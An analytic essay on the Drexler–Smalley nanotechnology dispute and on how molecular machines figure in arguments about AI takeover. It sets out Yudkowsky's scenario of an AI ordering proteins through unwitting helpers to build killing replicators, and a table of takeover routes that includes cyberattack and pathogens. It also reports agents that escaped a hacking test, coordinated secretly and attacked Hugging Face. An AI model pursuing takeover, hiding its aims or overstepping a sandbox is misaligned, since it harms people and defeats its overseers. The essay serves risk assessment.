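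Engineers can now build with DNA, a material that Drexler did not anticipate in his 1981 paper. In 2006 Paul Rothemund, at Caltech, mixed a long strand of virus DNA with more than 200 short strands designed to pin particular parts of it together. The long strand folded into flat shapes about 100 nanometres across, including smiling faces, and billions of copies formed at once in a drop of water. Others have used this method, called DNA origami, to make boxes and hinges. In 2016 Jonas Funke and Hendrik Dietz used a DNA hinge to adjust the average distance between two molecules in steps of 0.04 nanometres. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich built a DNA arm 25 nanometres long that an electric field could swing between chosen positions within milliseconds.

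Meanwhile, chemists had been making machines from much smaller molecules. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Bernard Feringa for linked rings, a ring that shuttles along an axle, and a motor that turns when light shines on it. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester had reported a ring that travels along a molecular track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them together. It is the closest chemists have come to an artificial ribosome, but it takes many hours to do what a real ribosome does in a fraction of a second.

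None of these machines has built anything like Drexler's rigid second generation. They work in liquids and make molecules like the ones biologists and chemists already made. Researchers have used scanning probe microscopes to place atoms in rigid solids, but without protein machines. No experiment has yet resolved Richard Jones's doubt that the first generation could build the second.

### The forecasts

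Smalley set no date when he said "never", so experiments had to test his claim one reaction at a time. Drexler's supporters did give dates, and every forecast whose date has passed was wrong. Freitas and Merkle forecast a nanofactory between 2015 and 2019, Yudkowsky forecast a war by 2015, and some advocates allowed five years for basic diamond mechanosynthesis. Kurzweil forecast that molecular assembly would be helping against poverty and disease by the 2020s. That forecast has three years left if it covers the whole decade, but it will almost certainly fail too, because the state of the art is a pattern of 18 carbon atoms.

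Supporters can fairly reply that hardly anyone paid for the work, since the NNI funded none of it. But the Ottawa company's record suggests that money alone would not have made the forecasts come true. In December 2025, eight years after the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it, the company reported in a paper with 60 authors that it had removed a hydrogen atom for the first time. A larger programme might have gone faster, but it is hard to believe that one would have built a working nanofactory by 2013, when this company needed most of a decade for the first step, even with better microscopes and computers.

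The table shows the current status of the main claims on both sides. The verdicts based on the company's papers could change if those results fail to replicate.

| Claim | Who made it | Verdict in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positional chemistry needs a crowd of fingers | Smalley, 2001 | Wrong. One tool is enough on a flat surface; two tools at one spot remain untested. |
| The tool often cannot let go of its load | Smalley, 2001 | Depends on the tool and the surface. It released its load 93% of the time on capped silicon and 54% on bare silicon. |
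| Precise reactions need a liquid | Smalley, 2003 | Wrong. The Osaka group worked in a vacuum in 2003. |
| The list of reliable reactions is very short | Smalley, 2003 | True so far. Experimenters have shown a handful, with few elements, but few people have looked. |
| A self-replicating assembler is impossible | Smalley, 2001 and 2003 | Unproven. Nobody has found a law against it or come close to building one. |
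| Reactions will run at megahertz speeds | Drexler, 2003 | Untested. Present microscopes are hundreds of millions of times slower, mainly because of the instrument. |
| Reactions will be as reliable as computer switches | Drexler, 2003 | Not shown. The best carbon placement fails 7% of the time. |
| Engineers can design proteins before they can predict natural ones | Drexler, 1981 | Right. Top7 came 17 years before reliable prediction. |
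| Protein machines can build a rigid second generation | Drexler, 1981 | Not shown. Nobody has done it. |
| Assemblers or nanofactories will arrive by a stated date | Freitas and Merkle, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil | Wrong wherever the date has passed, and almost certainly wrong for the 2020s. |

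## Nanotechnology as a step in arguments about AI takeover

Some writers on AI risk expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to develop molecular nanotechnology soon after it comes into existence, although the best carbon pattern yet built by mechanosynthesis contains 18 atoms. In their arguments about AI takeover, they use the technology to explain how a program running on other people's computers could stop needing people.

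### Yudkowsky's scenario

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do almost any intellectual work, will kill everyone. In the second entry, he claims that a capable enough system with some access to the outside world will easily gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". His usual example is nanotechnology. In his scenario, the system gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins. The proteins form a simple factory, which builds better machines, which build what he calls "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread worldwide on the wind, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment.

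This takeover scenario is Drexler's 1981 plan, in which protein machines build a rigid second generation of machines, except that an AI does the engineering and the timetable is much shorter. When Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wanted AI in order to forestall such machines, but by 2022 he expected AI to build them.

He calls the scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well. In it, the machines kill the people who might interfere and replace their labour, which the AI would otherwise need for electricity, chips and repairs.

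Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology to indicate how capable a dangerous AI would be. He thinks humanity gets only one try at controlling an AI that can build nanomachines, since a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. He also thinks the first developers of a controllable AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building an uncontrollable one. His usual example is nanomachines that burn all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. He says he does not recommend this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

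In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They moved most of the material on nanotechnology to an online supplement. On its page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, their best guess is that a superintelligence could develop machines like Drexler's, because the task seems to them to require mostly thinking. They add that this guess "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book", and that the book's takeover story deliberately doesn't rely on it.

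Molecular machines do appear at the end of that story, in a chapter about a superintelligence that has already won. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares classify the chapter's "neo-ribosomes" and tiny machines as molecular nanotechnology and call all the chapter's technologies speculative. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler accordingly writes that the book does not argue for a specific sequence of steps to extinction.

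Yudkowsky never made nanotechnology a formal premise, even in 2022. But it was the only concrete route he described in that entry, and his image of everyone dying in the same second came from it. He and Soares still forecast it in effect, writing in the supplement that the most likely outcome is that a superintelligence finds some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology and humanity then loses.

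### What titotal found

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), published in September 2023 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, looked into whether anybody could make such machines. titotal found no matches for the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" on Google Scholar, and its first appearance online seemed to be a Twitter post by Yudkowsky in September 2021. To most chemists, a diamondoid is one of a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but supporters of molecular nanotechnology use the word for almost any very stiff solid with strong bonds.

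The real research behind the phrase was on diamond mechanosynthesis, by Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators. They had planned to assemble structures by machine on a large scale by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all their listed publications were theoretical or computational. Calculations in one paper, about a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond, showed that two of these tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tool could also ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour. When the tool pulled away, taking the carbon with it needed less energy than leaving it behind. In a later paper, researchers from the same circle claimed that the tool released the carbon every time, which titotal found hard to believe but did not feel qualified to rule out.

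Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham was the only experimental group that had joined the project, and Moriarty was the only expert titotal consulted. He explained by email that his group had spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a metal sample for repair and then back, which is very slow. The group switched to silicon after about a year. When asked about Yudkowsky's scenario, Moriarty replied that "marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon".

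At the current rate of research, titotal guessed, molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. Proteins did not solve the problem, in titotal's view, because a protein factory would still have to stop its tools from sticking together and would probably hold them less steadily than a computer-controlled microscope would.

This is a good account of the experiments that academics had published, and it states its limits openly. But it relies on one expert, Moriarty, who had been a critic of the programme since 2004. The funder Open Philanthropy had also consulted him, among others, for its own investigation, as shown in its record of a 2014 conversation, *Philip Moriarty, Professor of Physics, University of Nottingham*, so any agreement between the two assessments partly reflects his judgement.

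### What the experiments of 2026 change

titotal called diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and wrote that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard. The Canadian Bank Note Company's researchers in Ottawa were already working on it, out of public view, and in 2026 they reported doing it on silicon. If other laboratories can repeat this, titotal was wrong that the field had stalled at its first step.

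titotal guessed that the theorists might have produced something useful to experimenters if they had studied silicon as well as diamond. That guess looks more plausible now, because silicon is where the method worked.

The main objection still stands, because nobody has yet made the method work on diamond or anywhere near factory speed. Moriarty complained that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. That is a little out of date, because the Ottawa team has cut a trench and built short chains, though neither is close to a machine.

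### Could such machines exist?

Yudkowsky's scenario combines a claim about physics with a claim about how quickly an AI could do the engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares support the physical claim with examples from biology. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micron across (a thousandth of a millimetre) that copy themselves, mostly in ten to twenty hours, and ribosomes build whatever protein their instructions specify. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution could not get close to the physical limits because it can only make small changes that are each immediately useful. For example, a nerve in the giraffe runs from the brain down the neck, around the aorta and back up to the throat, because evolution kept lengthening a layout inherited from fish.

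Sunlight could supply enough energy for the doubling time of about an hour that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Drexler's designs. A solid diamond sphere one micron across weighs about 1.8 × 10^-15 kilograms. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 million joules per kilogram, so making the sphere takes at least about 6 × 10^-8 joules. Averaged over day and night, sunlight delivers very roughly 200 watts per square metre. A sphere that used a tenth of the light falling on it would collect that much energy in just over an hour.

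To replicate, a sphere that collects enough energy also has to capture carbon, carry out every reaction, and keep working in air and water full of molecules that react with its tools. *Nanosystems* avoids that last problem by keeping the chemistry inside a sealed factory. The post *grey goo is unlikely* adds that iron shortages often limit the growth of algae and bacteria, so a machine that needed much of any scarce element would have the same trouble. Yudkowsky's version avoids scarce elements by using only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which rules out the metals an engineer would want.

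The supplement also contrasts diamond with proteins, which mostly hold their shape through weak forces that it compares to static cling. A reply, *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, objects that there is more than one kind of strength. For example, a large diamond crystal resists a sudden blow less well than some protein materials. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that diamond is the more fragile material.

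Diamond matters less than this argument suggests. A microscopic self-copying machine does not need to be made of a hard material to kill people, as many bacteria show. It is therefore certain that something self-replicating and very dangerous can exist, but the more ambitious claim, that a general-purpose factory much better than anything alive is possible, is as unproven as it was in 2003.

### Could an AI design them with few experiments?

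Yudkowsky cites protein folding to support his claim about speed. Critics used to tell him that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, and he says he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2. This is a fair point, but AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over about fifty years. By comparison, the Ottawa company's three main papers describe several hundred attempts at a handful of reactions. Physicists cannot work out what happens at very high energies by thinking harder about low-energy data, and a designer of rigid molecular machines may face a similar gap. *Contra EY*, a reply to the 2022 list, is mainly about whether an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error.

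The Ottawa results are some evidence that experiments will be hard to avoid, because the team could not have predicted from its bond calculations that its carbon tool would work. A superintelligence would presumably calculate better, but it would still need to know when to trust its calculations, and people normally find that out by testing them.

Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also in the supplement. They say an AI could replace some tests with simulations, run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, combine several tests and separate the results by reasoning, or build devices that test faster. These methods are all sensible, and human laboratories already use most of them. The disagreement is about how much time they would save.

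A rough formula shows how much depends on it. Suppose a project would take people *T* years, and a fraction *e* of that time goes on experiments that nobody can hurry. If an AI does all the rest 10,000 times faster, the speed advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares use for thinking, then

time needed = *T* × (*e* + (1 − *e*)/10,000)

Using titotal's figure of 60 years, the project takes 18 years if *e* is 30 per cent, three years if it is 5 per cent and about seven months if it is 1 per cent. Beyond a certain point, faster thinking hardly shortens the project. But the 60 years is a guess about a field in which hardly anyone works, and an AI with many laboratories could run experiments in parallel, so the true figures could be much lower. They could also be higher, since 60 years was titotal's minimum.

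Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made the best reply to titotal in the comments. He agreed that ordinary human research would probably not produce nanofactories in our lifetimes, but thought the relevant question was what a million cooperating superintelligences could do in a few years with a nation of people carrying out their instructions. titotal doubted that the superintelligences would cooperate or that everyone in such a nation would keep quiet. titotal also argued that an AI working in secret would either have to rely on human laboratories, and so work at human speed, or need people to build an automated laboratory first. Kokotajlo accepted that secrecy would make the task significantly harder.

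### What forecasters have guessed

In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had begun to fund work on risks from AI, published *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a brief study of Drexler's technology under its later name. The study found "little consensus about its feasibility", or about how or when anyone might develop the technology. Open Philanthropy was more concerned about cheap and plentiful new weapons than about gray goo, which would require deliberate design. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, keeps the study on its website with a note that some of the content may be out of date, and does not appear to have replaced it.

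Ben Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated in 2022 when advanced nanotechnology might arrive, after about nine months of full-time work on the subject. To meet his definition, the technology had to use nanoscale machinery to make a wide range of excellent products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and make its own weight in products within three days. He guessed a 1–2 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If the technology was possible at all, his median arrival date was about 2110.

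This low figure is not the one that matters for AI takeover, because it leaves out the cases in which powerful AI comes first. For those, Snodin multiplied three guesses:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (AI then develops it by 2040) ≈ 3%

The last two factors together give a 20 per cent chance that nanotechnology follows by 2040 if transformative AI arrives before then. The total rises in proportion to the probability of such AI, so it would be 12 per cent if that probability were 60 per cent instead of Snodin's 16.

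| Question | Who | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying, diamond-like nanofactory possible? | Kokotajlo, 2023 | About 80% |
| | titotal, 2023 | 0–10% |
| Is some artificial replicator more impressive than bacteria possible, in any material? | Kokotajlo, 2023 | 95% |
| | titotal, 2023 | Over 95%, but perhaps not by much |
| Will advanced nanotechnology arrive by 2040 without transformative AI? | Snodin, 2022 | 1–2% |
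| Will it arrive by 2040 if transformative AI comes first? | Snodin, 2022 | About 20% |
| Could a million superintelligences build something like a nanofactory in a few years? | Kokotajlo, 2023 | About 50%, and about 5% for a diamond-like one |
| | titotal, 2023 | Probably not |

These numbers are too rough to rely on heavily. Snodin called his made up and unstable, and Kokotajlo dismissed his own in cruder terms. Still, the numbers show that the two sides hardly disagree about whether some such machine is possible, but do disagree about diamond and speed.

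One reader told Snodin that the chance without AI was below one in 10,000, because several successive breakthroughs would be needed and nobody stood to profit from the early ones. Snodin replied that he was not especially convinced by his own figure and would welcome work showing that it was too high, but he still gave some weight to the lack of a good published rebuttal of Drexler. He appears not to have published a new estimate. In 2022 he had already named the Canadian Bank Note project as one of the two main efforts. He doubted that microscopes were the best route, but said unexpectedly fast progress with them might be the most likely way for him to be wrong. Nine carbon transfers in a series of experiments are progress, but not enough to change a forecast for 2040 much.

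The literature on atomically precise manufacturing gives forecasters little help. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) complain in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* that older, speculative papers dominate it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a career advice page for people who want to reduce these risks, rates them as possibly significant but less urgent than others because the technology receives so little funding.

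### The argument without molecular machines

Suppose an AI cannot get molecular nanotechnology, or cannot get it soon enough to matter. The argument that AI could take over still depends on four claims: (1) AI systems become more capable than people, or as capable and far more numerous; (2) some of them pursue aims that people would try to stop; (3) those systems can gain enough power that people fail to stop them; and (4) they can keep themselves running afterwards. Nanotechnology is relevant only to the last two.

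Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues for those two without relying on any exotic technology. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued that the computers needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He compared the copies to a large and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to overthrow civilisation and can act only through the internet. Having no bodies would handicap the AIs, but they could earn money, hire people and take over machines.

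The table compares, in general terms, what each route would give such a population.

| Route | What an AI could gain | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Money, secrets, computers to run on | Hands; people can disconnect and repair machines |
| Persuasion and payment | Human helpers, political influence | Secrecy and speed, since helpers talk and work at human pace |
| Engineered pathogens | The power to kill or threaten very many people | Workers to run power stations and chip factories afterwards |
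| Ordinary robots and factories | A replacement for human labour | Time; building them takes years and people would see it |
| Molecular machines | All of these at once, if they work | Proof that anyone can build them, quickly or at all |

The first four routes can be combined, and together they cover most of what the fifth would provide. They are least able to replace human workers. An AI that killed its workers before it had robots to do their jobs would soon lose its electricity, so it would have reason to wait, behave well, and let people build the robots for ordinary commercial reasons. Or it could take control and keep people working, as conquerors usually have.

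Doubts about molecular nanotechnology do little to weaken the claim that AI systems could take power from people, provided one accepts the premises about the systems' abilities and aims. Kokotajlo, who takes nanotechnology seriously, said that if it took ten years or more, superintelligences would probably have better ways of taking over. The doubts count more against the claim that everybody would die at once and without warning. A slower takeover that relies on human helpers and visible factories could fail at more points, and people might survive a failed attempt and learn from it. This weakens Yudkowsky's view that humanity gets only one try, but does not refute it, because a gradual loss of control can also become irreversible.

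How far someone's overall estimate should fall depends on how much of it rested on this one route. If an AI could succeed by any of several independent routes with probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, its chance of succeeding by at least one is

1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)(1 − *p₃*)…

If an AI has four independent routes to takeover, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent, and removing one route lowers it to 66 per cent. If nanotechnology has a 60 per cent chance and the three other routes have 10 per cent each, removing nanotechnology lowers the total from 71 per cent to 27 per cent. Real routes are not independent, because the same intelligence would help with all of them, so removing any one would lower the total by less.

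According to titotal, the philosopher Émile Torres cites diamondoid bacteria as a reason to dismiss AI risk and calls the idea "patently ridiculous". That is a good reason only if the case for AI risk depends on the bacteria. titotal wrote that the post examined one proposed method and was not meant to refute AI risk as a whole. Defenders who call the bacteria just an example should still lower their estimates of the risk somewhat if the example proves implausible, because Yudkowsky presumably chose the clearest example he had.

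## The dispute as a precedent for judging AI risk

People who cite the dispute in arguments about AI usually draw one of two lessons. Sceptics of AI risk point out that a detailed theory, a popular book and an institute outside the universities produced a fear that later faded, and they expect fears about AI to fade too. People who worry about AI point out that an eminent scientist declared something impossible after misdescribing it, and that many of his colleagues believed him. Both sides have the facts about nanotechnology mostly right, but those facts support weaker conclusions about AI than either side draws.

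### The fear of gray goo

The science writer Philip Ball, in *Techno-pipe dreams*, compares gray goo in the late 1990s with superintelligent AI today. He finds Bill Joy's warnings in 2000 very similar to those of technology leaders who now fear that AI will surpass people and decide it can do without them. He recalls that, at the time of Joy's warnings, nanotechnology seemed likely to bring utopia or disaster, while AI seemed to be making little progress. The essay's subtitle warns readers not to let Silicon Valley's "magical thinking" trick them again.

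Like Drexler's movement, AI risk advocacy had an institute outside the universities and a widely read book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky openly took Drexler as a model.

However, Drexler's detailed theory had little to do with the fear. *Nanosystems* describes a fixed factory with nothing in it that could escape. The fear came from one chapter of *Engines of Creation* and from novelists. *Nanotechnology and the Gray Goo Scenario* (2018), a study of these stories, treats Drexler's chapter as "a mere intimation" of the scenario, which undersells the chapter. The study finds the full end of the world in Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a novel about intelligent cells that a researcher smuggles out of his laboratory. It was published in 1985, a year before *Engines of Creation*.

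Drexler helped end the fear of grey goo. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" and repeated the argument he and Phoenix had made in their 2004 paper. He also complained that press coverage was sometimes incoherent. One Australian newspaper had reported him as saying there was nothing to fear, then two sentences later as warning of a far more serious danger.

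People can stop fearing a technology because it proves harmless, because someone makes it safe, or because it is never built. Molecular nanotechnology was never built, so nobody knows whether cheap nanofactories would have set off an arms race. The case therefore provides little evidence about the dangers of a technology people already have, such as AI.

Joy's essay warned about robots and engineered organisms as well as nanobots. Concern about AI has grown greatly since 2000, and governments still worry about engineered pathogens. If the whole essay is taken as the precedent, one of its three fears has faded.

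Richard Jones recalls in *The slow road to digital matter* that Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. Jones thinks the nanotechnology remains largely unrealised, but says nobody can doubt the huge progress in AI. A reader in 2005 who dismissed both forecasts because they came from the same enthusiast would have been right about nanotechnology but at least too hasty about AI.

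### The eminent scientist who said "never"

According to Richard Jones's *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, J. Storrs Hall, who debated Jones in 2005, still maintains that nobody has proved the designs in *Nanosystems* impossible and blames the scientific establishment for the lack of progress. In online discussions, some people who worry about AI go further and argue that those who scoffed at assemblers scoffed at AI for the same bad reasons.

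The record partly supports this. Smalley did misdescribe Drexler's proposal, but his opponents have still not answered his point about the short list of reliable reactions. Other critics, such as Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, described the proposals accurately and still doubted them.

Some retellings credit Smalley with other critics' arguments. The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* credits him with pointing out the effects of viscosity, Brownian motion and surface forces. Its writer has a degree in nanotechnology and reluctantly came to side with Smalley. In the published dispute, those were mainly Richard Jones's objections, while Smalley argued about fingers, enzymes and water. People remember the Nobel laureate and attribute the better arguments to him, which makes him look more reliable than he was.

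Smalley's practical advice was also better than his reasoning. An expert can be wrong about why something won't work and still be right that it won't work soon. An official who believed Smalley in 2004 would have planned better for the next twenty years than one who believed Freitas and Merkle's forecast of a nanofactory between 2015 and 2019.

Richard Jones doubts that prejudice held the field back. He writes that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a great way to make a career, and that an American quarrel did not bind scientists elsewhere. Hall has said that a billion dollars a year for a decade would have been enough. Jones replies that if so, somebody in Europe or the Far East would have spent it.

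Jones's argument is good evidence against a conspiracy but weaker evidence that the machines are infeasible. Funders in other countries read the same magazines and asked similar experts, and a programme with no product for decades struggles to win funding anywhere. His claim that there had been "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version of nanotechnology also needs qualifying now, if the Ottawa company's results hold up.

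An urgent reason to fund molecular nanotechnology might not have been enough to produce it. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a post about the prediction in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers would arrive within 30 years, asks why the military never paid for them. Its writer once thought nanotechnology would probably exist by now if Americans had had good reason in 2001 to fear that Al Qaeda was researching it, but abandoned that view after reading about the Manhattan Project and watching the world respond to COVID-19.

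Smalley predicted that molecular nanotechnology would remain a pipe dream, and Edge's *MOLECULAR MANUFACTURING* says, "Nobody knows whether he was right about that." This is still true of the nanofactory, though experimenters have since settled some smaller points.

### How Drexler's supporters and the chemists fell out

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser studied the case to learn how young fields grow and what donors can do to help. He had led the Singularity Institute, since renamed MIRI, before joining Open Philanthropy, which was starting to fund research on risks from AI. He chose his cases partly for their resemblance to AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016.

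Muehlhauser compared molecular nanotechnology to cryonics, another field that had hardly grown in decades. In both, he thought, advocates wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work. They got a lot of press attention, which annoyed scientists in the neighbouring field, some of whom wrongly suspected that the publicity had also brought the advocates a lot of money. The advocates then made things worse by writing dismissively about the scientists they needed to recruit, and the scientists shut them out in return.

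He wrote that doubts about whether the technologies could work might fully explain the slow growth, and that he was very uncertain whether the quarrels had made much difference. He had also spent less time on these two cases than on his main one, bioethics.

Those doubts are justified. His detailed examples of exclusion all concern cryonics and come from a cryonicist's own account, in which scientists who freeze living tissue changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. He gives no comparable examples for nanotechnology. The order of events also fits only roughly. Drexler published a technical paper in 1981, five years before his popular book, but the full calculations came six years after the book. In 2004, well after *Nature* and *Scientific American* had ridiculed the field, Freitas and Merkle compared organic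 chemists to an explosives expert misjudging the atomic bomb.

Early AI risk advocates behaved similarly. Yudkowsky published long essays online instead of papers in journals, and he was often scathing about AI researchers, but by 2023 Bengio and other leading researchers shared the advocates' concern. The advocates had become more polite by then, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had described the problem in terms that machine-learning researchers recognised. But AI had also become far more capable, and the researchers who changed their minds mostly give that as their reason. Drexler might have got a fairer hearing if he had been more polite to chemists, but that would not have made his tools work.

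The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI* draws a different lesson, based on the nanotechnology that did get funded. Written by innovation researchers, it argues that AI developers may be failing to apply what people learned from nanotechnology about involving a wide range of experts and other affected people. This is sensible advice on how to introduce a technology, but it does not help anyone decide whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

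### Ten technology fields compared

Studying one or two failures cannot show what made them different from successes. In a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment looked for these differences by comparing ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology. They asked when each field became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract money and experts without depending on a small group of people or funders. They also recorded which of 29 factors were present in each field each year, in most cases from 1920 to 2020. The factors included a prestigious advocate, a working community of researchers and government interest.

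Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, including fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and AI itself. The two that did not were atomically precise manufacturing (Drexler's programme) and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, a programme to repair the damage ageing does to the body. All eight successful fields had an early prototype and no pushback from mainstream scientists when they became self-sustaining, while the other two had pushback and no prototype.

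A match like this can arise by chance when researchers check many factors. If a factor is missing from exactly two of ten fields at random, the chance that those two are the failures is 1 in 45. With 29 independent factors, two or more perfect matches would occur by chance at most about 14 per cent of the time. So Snodin was probably right that chance is not the explanation, but the evidence is weak.

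How the pair chose their fields matters more. Snodin says they struggled to find data on fields that had started well and then failed, and that their two examples probably reflect the futurist and effective altruist circles they knew. Fields that people hear about in those circles may be especially ambitious and especially likely to provoke scientists.

The study also cannot show whether pushback stops a field from growing, because scientists may push back against fields that have produced few results. The history of DNA nanotechnology fits this explanation. Its founder, the chemist Ned Seeman, worked for about twenty years with few others, but he kept producing experimental structures while Drexler's programme produced calculations. Other groups joined Seeman's field once the tools were good enough.

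Some of the results count against common explanations of Drexler's failure. The successful fields often had no prestigious advocate, so the lack of one need not have been fatal. Both unsuccessful fields had received roughly $2 million a year or more for at least a decade from funders willing to risk failure. Supporters who say that nobody paid for the work are therefore exaggerating, although $2 million a year would cover little of the cost of a factory. The two fields had not run out of time either, since they had existed for 31 and 40 years and lab-grown meat took 63 years to become self-sustaining.

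Snodin and Kinniment studied fields that try to build something, while researchers on AI risk try to prevent a harm. The study's result therefore applies more directly to the feared technologies than to research on AI risk. People who feared gray goo were worried about the product of a field that never got going, whereas AI comes from a field that Snodin and Kinniment count among the successes.

### The usual signs of pseudoscience

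A quicker way to judge an alarming claim is to ask whether it looks like pseudoscience, but philosophers have never agreed on what pseudoscience is. Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be refutable by some possible observation. By his standard, Smalley's claim that assemblers could never work was more scientific than Drexler's claim that they were possible, though a refutable claim can still be false. A single working assembler would refute Smalley's claim, whereas no failed experiment can show that every design will fail. In 1983 Larry Laudan argued that philosophers should stop looking for a single test that separates science from pseudoscience.

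In practice, people use lists of warning signs. The table applies four common ones to molecular nanotechnology as it stood in 2003.

| Warning sign | Did it fit in 2003? | Did it predict what happened? |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments | Mostly. Experimenters had moved single atoms and molecules, but nobody had built anything on diamond. | It predicted slow progress, but single-tip reactions later worked. |
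| Few endorsements from specialists | Yes | Specialists were right about the difficulty and the dates, and wrong where they relied on fingers or water. |
| Publication outside journals | Partly. The 1981 paper and several calculations were in journals; the best-known claims were in books and on websites. | Hardly. Journals published both the sound case for protein design and designs that nobody has built. |
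| Unwillingness to revise | Mostly not. Drexler had dropped free-roaming replicators by 1992. | His revisions were sound. His supporters' dates were not. |

Anyone who relied on these signs in 2003 would have correctly expected little from the field for a long time. The signs were much less useful for telling which claims were true. Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* reports that some scientists accused Drexler of disregarding basic chemistry by supposing that atoms could be put into arbitrary arrangements. That was a fair criticism of his 1986 claims, but it did not apply to his argument that engineers could design proteins, which experimenters confirmed the month before the letters appeared.

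Warning signs describe a group of people and how they work, so the same signs applied to every part of Drexler's programme. It contained a correct claim about proteins, a claim about positional chemistry that later experiments partly support, forecasts that failed, and a proposal for a general-purpose factory that nobody can yet assess.

The signs also fit Smalley's side uncomfortably well. He did no experiments on mechanosynthesis. He made his case in *Scientific American* and *Chemical & Engineering News*, neither of which is a research journal, and he dropped the sticky fingers objection without saying so. But the specialists agreed with him, and that was probably the most informative of the four signs, because chemists knew from experience how often a planned reaction goes wrong.

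Most of these signs also applied to AI risk advocacy in 2005, when it had no experiments, hardly any support from AI researchers, and a mostly online literature. An observer who used the checklist would have dismissed Yudkowsky's warning that a capable system will do harm if its makers give it the wrong measure of success. Experimenters have since seen AI systems exploit badly chosen measures many times, though not on a scale that threatens humanity.

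### What is different about AI

The clearest difference between the two cases is that powerful AI systems exist. In 2003 nobody could test an assembler, so Drexler and Smalley had to argue from calculations and analogies. Today researchers can run an AI system on thousands of tasks and count its failures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks each new model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The essay *Is This the Singularity?* reports that Anthropic's models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May 2026, and that OpenAI has announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. Both are companies' claims about their own products, but outsiders can check a proof and try the released models.

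AI systems have also begun to cause the sort of trouble people predicted. OpenAI concluded in an August 2026 technical report that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried out an attack that July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be in an isolated test of their hacking skills. According to METR's independent investigation, also published in August, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

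The Hugging Face break-in is evidence for part of the argument about AI risk. The agents pursued a target their makers had set, by means their makers did not intend, and the isolation failed. OpenAI identified them as the likely attackers only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, because the agents were already taking part in a hacking test, Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI moved to contain them. Still, people worried about gray goo in 2003 had no comparable incident to cite, because nobody had built the replicators they feared.

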